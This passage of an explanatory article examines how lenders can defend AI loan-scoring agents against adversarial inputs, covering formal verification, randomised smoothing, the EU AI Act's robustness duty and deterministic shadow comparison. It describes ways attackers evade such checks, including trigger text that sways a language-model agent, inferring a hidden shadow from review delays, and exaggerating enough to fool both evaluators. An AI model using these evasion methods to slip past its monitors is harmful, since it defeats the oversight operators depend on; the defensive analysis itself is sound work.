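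After every repair, the tester has to run a new search against the repaired agent. The failures from the previous round can then go into the fixed suite.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can give a stronger answer than a search. The tester specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and the program either finds an input in that region that produces the output or proves that none exists. For the loan applicant, the region might be every version of her true application that overstates her income by up to 10% and her time in the job by up to one year, and the forbidden output would be an approval. A proof would cover every combination within those limits.

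The distance formula from the earlier section provides such a proof for the linear scorecard, but proofs are harder for neural networks. The program that Corsi and colleagues used starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of possible outputs one layer at a time, but the calculated range is often too wide.

Suppose one part of a network adds the debt ratio *d* to the log-odds of default, and another part subtracts any amount by which *d* exceeds 0.5. For *d* between 0 and 1, together they add at most 0.5. But the program calculates limits for each part separately. The first can add as much as 1 and the second may subtract nothing, so the program can guarantee only that the total is at most 1. If it splits the range of *d* into ten equal pieces and checks each one, the guaranteed limit falls to 0.6. More pieces bring it closer to 0.5.

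Splitting works well with one input, but splitting ten inputs into ten pieces each gives ten billion boxes to check. Verifying neural networks is another NP-complete problem. The standard networks in the grid experiment had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Schwerdtner and colleagues argued in 2020 that verification couldn't handle industry-sized networks without giving up some rigor. Corsi and colleagues also found that larger networks had more bad inputs. On the grid, the share of bad inputs rose from 0.09% for the smallest network to 0.20% for the largest. They suggest using small networks where safety matters, which would also make verification easier.

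Tree ensembles suit exact methods better. The optimization program that Kantchelian and colleagues used finds the smallest change that flips a decision and proves that no smaller change can. If the lender stops the program early, it still gives a lower limit on the size of the change needed. The proof holds for the distance measure the lender chose, such as the number of altered fields or the largest single change.

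*Randomised smoothing* can provide a guarantee for models that are too large to verify. The operator replaces the model with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original model on every copy and returns the most common decision. With two possible decisions and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed decision can't change within a straight-line distance of

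*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the more common decision, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations of the normal distribution.

On the rescaled scorecard, with σ = 0.1, the lender would decline 79.6% of the applicant's noisy copies. That gives *R* = 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.083, which is exactly her distance to the decision boundary. For other models, the true distance is at least *R*.

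The operator has to estimate *p* from a sample. If the model declines all 3,000 noisy copies of an application, *p* is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before, and *R* is 0.31. Random sampling does support a claim about an attacker here, because the operator chooses the noise and the theorem covers every change within *R*. But the claim applies only to the smoothed model, which needs thousands of runs for each decision and may be less accurate. Normally distributed noise also makes little sense for a field such as the loan's purpose.

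A guarantee of this kind covers only changes up to a stated size, and many realistic attacks aren't small. Schwerdtner and colleagues make this objection about images, and it applies even more to text, where an applicant can add a whole paragraph. A proof that a decision is stable also doesn't show that the decision is right. If the agent wrongly approves an applicant, a large *R* only means that small corrections to her figures won't reverse the approval.

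Some properties don't depend on a distance. For example, a lender could use a verification program to try to prove that more debt never lowers the risk score for any application the form accepts. This may be feasible for a small model, and a proof would replace the monotonicity test on 1,000 past files.

### The EU's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require some operators to deal with adversarial inputs. According to the European Commission's summary, high-risk systems must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Support-ticket routing is not normally high-risk either.

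According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the article's cybersecurity paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The measures must suit the risks and circumstances. The text reproduced by another firm, Mishcon de Reya, requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, but only "where appropriate". A loan applicant may not be an unauthorised third party, since the lender invited her to fill in the form. The clause on adversarial examples seems to fit her better because it describes the inputs rather than the people who send them.

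These duties start later than the EU originally planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 20, 2026) reports that they will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027. The amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, fixes the date regardless of when technical standards are published. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the amendment left the core requirements unchanged.

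A scoring system already in use before the start date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could give a lender a reason to leave a weak model alone. Whether retraining a model to withstand an attack counts as a significant change may depend on how much else the lender alters.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no pass mark or testing method, and leaves benchmarks and methods of measurement to later work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* finds shortcomings in the legal text and aims to inform that work. Until benchmarks exist, a lender has to make its own case that its level of robustness is appropriate. Passing every test in a fixed suite would be weak support for that case. Success rates for specified attackers and attack budgets, reported with the expected losses, would at least relate the result to the risk,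 as the Act requires.

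## What does deterministic shadow comparison catch, and what does it miss?

*Deterministic shadow comparison* runs a second evaluator that always gives the same output for the same input, and compares its result with the agent's. A case where the two disagree is a *divergence*. The shadow can run on every real application, so it doesn't rely on testers thinking of attacks in advance.

"Deterministic shadow comparison" doesn't seem to have a settled definition in research or industry, although engineers do say a program runs "in shadow" when it processes live cases without affecting what happens to them. The closest documented practice is a feature of Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how customers can "shadow-test" a rule on an AI agent's live requests. The platform applies the rule to every request without enforcing the result, and counts the requests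 where the rule would have changed the decision.

### Three kinds of shadow

The simplest shadow is a set of **fixed rules or a scorecard**. The rules engine ezrules, for example, runs draft rules in shadow and shows their outcomes next to those of the live rules. A loan officer can read such rules and see why an applicant was refused. But they are cruder than the agent, so their results also differ from the agent's for many honest applicants.

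**A frozen earlier model** is usually closer to the agent. The lender keeps last year's model, with its weights, software and settings unchanged, and runs it on this year's applications. The lender can also do the reverse and run a new model on old cases. *The Agent Backfill Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post, points out that this is difficult because the company has already acted on those cases. If the new model would refuse a loan that the lender paid out in March, the lender has to decide what to do about that loan.

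**A formal policy engine** evaluates rules written in a restricted language with an exactly defined meaning. Amazon developed one such language, Cedar, for specifying who may do what in an application. Cedar's engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. On Amazon's agent platform, the engine sits between the agent and its tools, so a lender could forbid the agent to release money to anyone whose debts exceed half of their income. The engine checks whether an action breaks the policy but doesn't estimate anyone's risk.

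A language model could also act as the second evaluator, but it wouldn't be deterministic. Microsoft's *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026), a design record for a toolkit that controls agents, rejects using one for decisions made before an agent acts. It favors checks that developers can test and audit, and that don't depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". It also notes that guards built on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

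### Log the divergence or hold the money

The lender can log divergences and review them later, or hold the loan until someone has reviewed them. Logging doesn't delay honest customers, but a fraudster may have the money by the time anyone reads the log. Logging suits actions the lender can undo, such as sending a ticket to the wrong queue.

Holding an application prevents the loss but reveals to the attacker that the agent and the shadow disagreed. If the agent normally approves a loan within minutes, a two-day delay shows that the agent approved the application and the shadow rejected it. The attacker can then search for an input that both approve. The lender could make the delay less informative by also delaying a random selection of ordinary approvals, but some honest customers would then wait longer.

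AWS recommends logging a new rule's results first and enforcing the rule once they look right. According to its guide, a sustained count of zero changed decisions means that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a zero count provides little evidence about security, because a rule that attackers have learned to satisfy would also change no decisions.

### One false application, two shadows

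Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a language model agent that reads the whole application, including the loan-purpose box. The lender keeps the scorecard as a shadow, and on ordinary applications the two give about the same default probabilities. One version of the shadow takes all its inputs from the form and the credit file, while the other takes the applicant's start date from her employer's records instead. The agent's 15% in the last row is illustrative.

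| Application | Agent | Shadow using the form | Shadow using the job record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 31%, decline | 31%, decline | 31%, decline |
| One extra year, income overstated by 6% | 19.9%, approve | 19.9%, approve | 29%, decline |
| Two extra years | 14%, approve | 14%, approve | 31%, decline |
| Income overstated by 58% | Just under 20%, approve | Just under 20%, approve | Just under 20%, approve |
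| Truthful, with a trigger text added | 15%, approve | 31%, decline | 31%, decline |

The shadow that takes its inputs from the form misses all three lies. It does the same arithmetic as the agent on the same false figures, so their results match. It catches only the trigger text, which changes how the agent reads the case but isn't an input to the scorecard.

With the job record, the shadow also catches both lies about time in the job. In the second row it computes 29% instead of the true 31%, because it still uses the overstated income. It misses a lie about income alone. The shadow protects only the fields for which it has a source that the applicant can't alter. Cedar's security guide likewise advises keeping the data behind a policy engine's decisions out of reach of potential attackers.

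The lender should give the job record to the agent as well, because most of the protection against lies comes from having the record, not from comparing two evaluators. But an agent that reads both the record and the applicant's text might still base its decision on the text, as in the earlier example of a bank customer who claims that the account records are out of date. A separate scorecard can't make that mistake. A shadow is also useful when the record arrives after the agent has decided, for example in an overnight payroll file.

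### Differential testing and Cedar's bugs

Software engineers have used such comparisons for decades. In 1998, McKeeman described *differential testing*, in which a tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should produce the same result and investigates any difference. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. Csmith, which Yang and co-authors presented in 2011, generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. It exposed more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs.

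*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon tests Cedar in a similar way. The team wrote two versions of the engine's core, the production code and a *formal model*, which is much shorter and written in a language that lets a computer check proofs about it. They proved, for example, that the model always refuses a request if any "forbid" rule applies. Every day, a testing program generates millions of random rules and requests, runs them through both versions and reports any difference. The formal model is also faster, with a median of 6 microseconds per authorization against 10 for the production code.

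Writing the proofs exposed four bugs. Random testing found another 21, 10 by comparing the two versions and 11 by checking general properties, such as whether a rule stays the same after being printed and read back in.

The production code wasn't always at fault. In one of the ten cases, the formal model rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured text length in different units. Neither was simply wrong, because the developers hadn't defined "length", and they eventually dropped the feature. A divergence on a loan can likewise reveal a mistake in the shadow or an imprecise policy.

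Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed:

- Three needed inputs that the program never happened to generate. One of these made the rule checker run forever, and only the attempt to prove that it always stops brought this to light.
- Three involved malformed rules or data descriptions, which the program wasn't designed to produce.
- Three were in functions that the tests didn't call.

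Even inputs that reach the right code may test very little. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in one set of generated rules were just "true" or "false". A lender that compares its agent and shadow on ordinary applications has the same problem, since most applicants are far from the threshold and easy for both to evaluate. The lender should also run both on the attacks from its adversarial tests.

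The comparison is more informative for Cedar than for a lender. Cedar's two versions are supposed to agree on everything, so every difference is a mistake somewhere. The lender bought its agent because it expected better decisions than the scorecard's, so it wants the two to disagree sometimes. When they do, the lender can't tell from the divergence alone whether the agent was attacked or made a better decision.

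Unlike testing, a solver can prove that two sets of Cedar rules are equivalent. It searches all possible requests for one that only one set allows, and if none exists, the sets are equivalent. A lender could use this to check that a rewritten policy makes the same decisions as the original. The method doesn't extend to large language models, so for those the lender can compare only the cases it runs.

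### What bank guidance covers in 2026

Banks often run a *challenger model* next to the one in use and compare their results. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on such practices. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "benchmarking to other models" among the ways to assess a model when evaluating its theory is impractical. It doesn't use the word "challenger", but it does call for "effective challenge", by which it means criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed.

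This guidance covers the lender's scorecard, which is a statistical model, but not the language model or a shadow made of plain policy rules. The regulators exclude generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", although they still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for it. They also exclude deterministic rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. The older definition of a model did not expressly exclude such rules, according to the consultancy Management Solutions.

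In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and said it would request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A US bank therefore can't point to it as a standard for shadowing an AI agent.

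The regulators advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, because models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods can fail at the same time. That advice is still useful here because an agent and its shadow may also share some of these.

### Repeatable answers can be repeatably wrong

A deterministic shadow lets the lender replay a decision. An auditor can rerun a two-year-old application and get the same score. This works only if the lender saved everything the shadow used, including the version of the rules, the job record as it was that day, and the date. A rule that requires two years in the job can give a different answer if somebody replays it a year later with the current date.

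Determinism also helps with *attribution*, or finding out where a change came from. Suppose the agent and the shadow agreed about a set of test applications on Monday and disagree about 3% of them on Tuesday. If the shadow's rules and data are the same, the agent must have changed. *GroundEval* (2026), which describes a deterministic evaluator for AI agents, makes this argument for comparing versions of a model, since a fixed evaluator can't cause a difference in scores. But its evaluator checks only for certain failures, such as an agent using records it had no right to see or claiming a cause without support, and doesn't assess style or persuasiveness.

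A deterministic shadow can still be wrong. If a programmer compares an applicant's debts with monthly instead of annual income, the shadow will repeat the mistake on every application. A proof that the engine evaluates rules correctly doesn't show that the rules themselves are right. Cedar's developers take responsibility for the evaluation and leave the policies to their users. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write a policy in ordinary language and have the platform convert it to Cedar. If the conversion turns "at least two years" into "more than two years", the engine will consistently enforce the wrong limit.

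A lender also might not expect Cedar to ignore a rule that causes an error, for example because a field is missing. Suppose a "forbid" rule on high debts needs the applicant's income, and a "permit" rule doesn't mention income. If an applicant leaves the income field empty, the "forbid" rule fails and the engine allows the loan. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes in advance if the lender has described its data correctly and rejects requests that don't fit the description.

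A deterministic shadow is also easy to study from outside because it gives a clear, consistent answer to every query, so bisection works well on it. Bank customers who keep each deposit just below a reporting limit exploit this consistency. For the same reason, the earlier doubts about whether rule-based routers are safer than learned ones also apply to rule-based shadows.

### Why an agent disagrees with itself

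A language model can return different answers to identical requests. One reason is that operators often set the model to pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, to make the text more varied. Operators can switch this off, but rounding may still cause small differences.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. A language model adds billions of numbers, and the hardware may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is processing, so other users' requests can slightly change the applicant's score. The score can also change if the provider updates the model or the agent looks up a document that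 has changed since the last run.

Tiny differences can decide the case for an applicant at 19.9%, but they don't matter for one at 31%. The lender therefore has to measure how often divergence happens without an attack before treating it as a warning. It can take 1,000 applications whose details it has confirmed, run each through the agent ten times, and count how often the agent's results differ from each other and from the shadow's.

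Suppose 5% of honest applications are so close to the threshold that the agent's decision is effectively a coin toss. The agent will then disagree with any deterministic shadow on 2.5% of all honest applications. If the measured disagreement is 4%, the remaining 1.5% comes from lasting differences between the two evaluators, such as different weights.

The lender can reduce the random part by running the agent five times and taking the majority decision. If the agent approves an application in 90% of runs, this cuts the chance of the unusual answer from 10% to 0.9%. It doesn't help when the agent is equally likely to approve or decline, and it multiplies the cost by five. The lender could also ignore small differences in score, but then an attacker can shift the score by a small amount without being detected.

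### What 4,132 alerts contain

Even a low rate of honest divergence produces a lot of alerts, because honest applicants vastly outnumber attackers. Take a year with 100,000 applications, 200 of them attacks. Assume that the shadow diverges on 70% of the attacks and on 4% of the honest applications:

- 200 × 0.70 = 140 alerts about attacks
- 99,800 × 0.04 = 3,992 alerts about honest applicants

Of the 4,132 alerts, only 3.4% concern an attack, or about one in 30. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes almost 700 hours.

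This may still be worth the money. If a review costs $25 and a bad loan costs $8,000, the lender spends about $103,000 to prevent losses of up to $1.12 million. But a support desk with the same number of alerts, a review cost of $2 and a loss of $5 for each misrouted ticket would spend more than $8,000 to save $700.

The savings depend on reviewers recognizing the attacks. A reviewer who has just cleared 29 honest applicants may clear the thirtieth, an attacker, out of habit, especially if the file contains only the false figures that fooled the agent. A reviewer who phones the employer is much more likely to catch the attack.

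A lender can reduce the number of alerts by holding only divergences where the agent approves and the shadow refuses, since the others don't release any money. If half of the honest divergences are of this kind, 2,136 alerts remain and one in 15 is an attack. Reducing the honest divergence rate from 4% to 1% helps more, leaving 1,138 alerts, one in eight of which is an attack.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of whether the shadow still works. If attackers learn to get past it and the share of attacks it catches falls from 70% to 10%, the number of alerts drops only from 4,132 to 4,012, which a manager could easily attribute to chance.

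The other 60 attacks are among the 95,868 applications that raised no alert. A random check of 1,000 of those would find fewer than one attack on average. The lender could instead concentrate its checks on approvals just below the threshold, because an attacker who makes the smallest change needed for approval ends up there. AWS's related advice for setting a learned content filter's threshold without labelled data is to check samples from the high, low and middle ranges of its scores.

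### When both evaluators make the same mistake

The assumed 70% would be very optimistic if the agent and its shadow tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose each would wrongly approve 10% of bad applications. If their errors were independent, 1% of bad applications would get past both, but if the shadow shared half of the agent's errors, 5% would.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. Different students had made mistakes on the same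 difficult parts of the problem.

Learned models can also fail together because they often learn from the same records. In the transfer tests by Djilani and colleagues, a tree ensemble acting as a shadow for one of the neural networks would have raised an alert on only about one in ten of the bad loans altered to fool that network. STG, the network that held up well against transferred attacks, would have caught most of them. The choice of shadow therefore matters a great deal, but a lender that finds a model this robust should probably use it as the agent.

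These attacks weren't even aimed at the second model. An attacker who knows about the shadow can look for an input that satisfies both. Suppose the lender's shadow is an older scorecard,

*z* = −1.8 + 3.5*d* − 0.3*y* + 0.3*q*,

which gives less weight to years in the job. If the applicant falsely claims two extra years, the agent puts her default probability at 14%, but the older scorecard gives 27% and the lender holds the loan. If she claims four extra years, the agent gives 6% and the shadow 17%, so both approve.

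With the shadow in place, she has to exaggerate twice as much. This is an obstacle if bigger lies are easier to notice or harder to support. If nobody checks her start date, claiming six years is as easy as claiming four. She doesn't need to know the shadow's weights either, because she can just exaggerate more than she would need to fool the agent alone.

### Tramèr's proof

Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that noticing a suspicious input is not much easier than classifying it correctly. His result applies to any detector that sees the same input as the model, including a shadow that raises an alert when it disagrees with the agent.

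Assume that the agent and the shadow together are reliable up to a distance ε. They agree on the right answer for every honest application, and for any altered version within ε, they either still agree on the right answer or raise an alert. The following procedure then classifies altered applications correctly up to a distance of ε/2, without ever raising an alert:

1. Take an altered application *x′*, which lies within ε/2 of some honest application *x*.
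2. Search everything within ε/2 of *x′* for an application that raises no alert. At least one exists, because *x* itself is in that range.
3. Return the pair's answer for the application found. It lies within ε/2 of *x′*, and so within ε of *x*. Since it raised no alert, the answer must be right.

This construction shows that a good detector contains the information needed for a robust classifier, although the search in the second step could take too long to be practical. A claim that a shadow catches nearly every alteration up to a certain size therefore implies that robust classification is possible at half that size. Tramèr applied this test to published detectors. For most of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built, which he considered a reason to distrust the results.

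The proof also holds for a shadow that reads the employer's record, but the resulting classifier then reads that record too. Reliable outside information makes both detection and classification easier. A shadow with only the applicant's own figures must solve nearly the same problem as the agent.

### Decisions that never reach the shadow

Some operators save effort by checking only the cases the agent has marked as important, so they miss cases that an attacker has made the agent mark as unimportant. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) describes this gap in AI systems that look for security flaws, where deterministic validators can block a false finding but don't restore a true one that a manipulated model has suppressed.

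A payment company has the same problem if its agent raises fraud alerts and fixed rules then confirm or dismiss them. The rules can remove a false alert, but if a thief manipulates the agent into raising no alert, the rules never check his payment. The company would have to run the rules on every payment, including those the agent does not flag.

Holding only approvals creates a similar gap for the lender. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest applicant, nobody reviews the decision, even if the shadow would have approved her. The lender can log refusals where the shadow would have approved and review a sample. This takes less work than holding every divergence and may also uncover errors that no attacker caused.

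### Evidence from actual attacks

No published study seems to have measured how many adversarial inputs a deterministic shadow catches when running alongside a working decision agent. The figures for Cedar come from random inputs and from two programs that share an exact specification. The strongest result for a deterministic check under attack comes from the filter written in ordinary program code, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. But that filter was checking for known secrets, and nothing in the text of a loan application marks it as a bad loan.

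The transfer tests on credit models come closer to testing shadow comparison, because they measure how often a second model still rejects applications that the first wrongly approves. But all the models were learned and used the same altered fields, so the tests don't cover a shadow that uses verified records, which is the most promising design.

A lender can measure this on its own system with a set of honest applications, which establish the normal divergence rate, and a set of attacks that succeed against the agent alone. It should then repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows the shadow's rules, and again with one who doesn't but can tell from the delay when the lender has held an application. If the share of attacks caught falls sharply in the last two tests, detection depended on attackers not knowing about the shadow.
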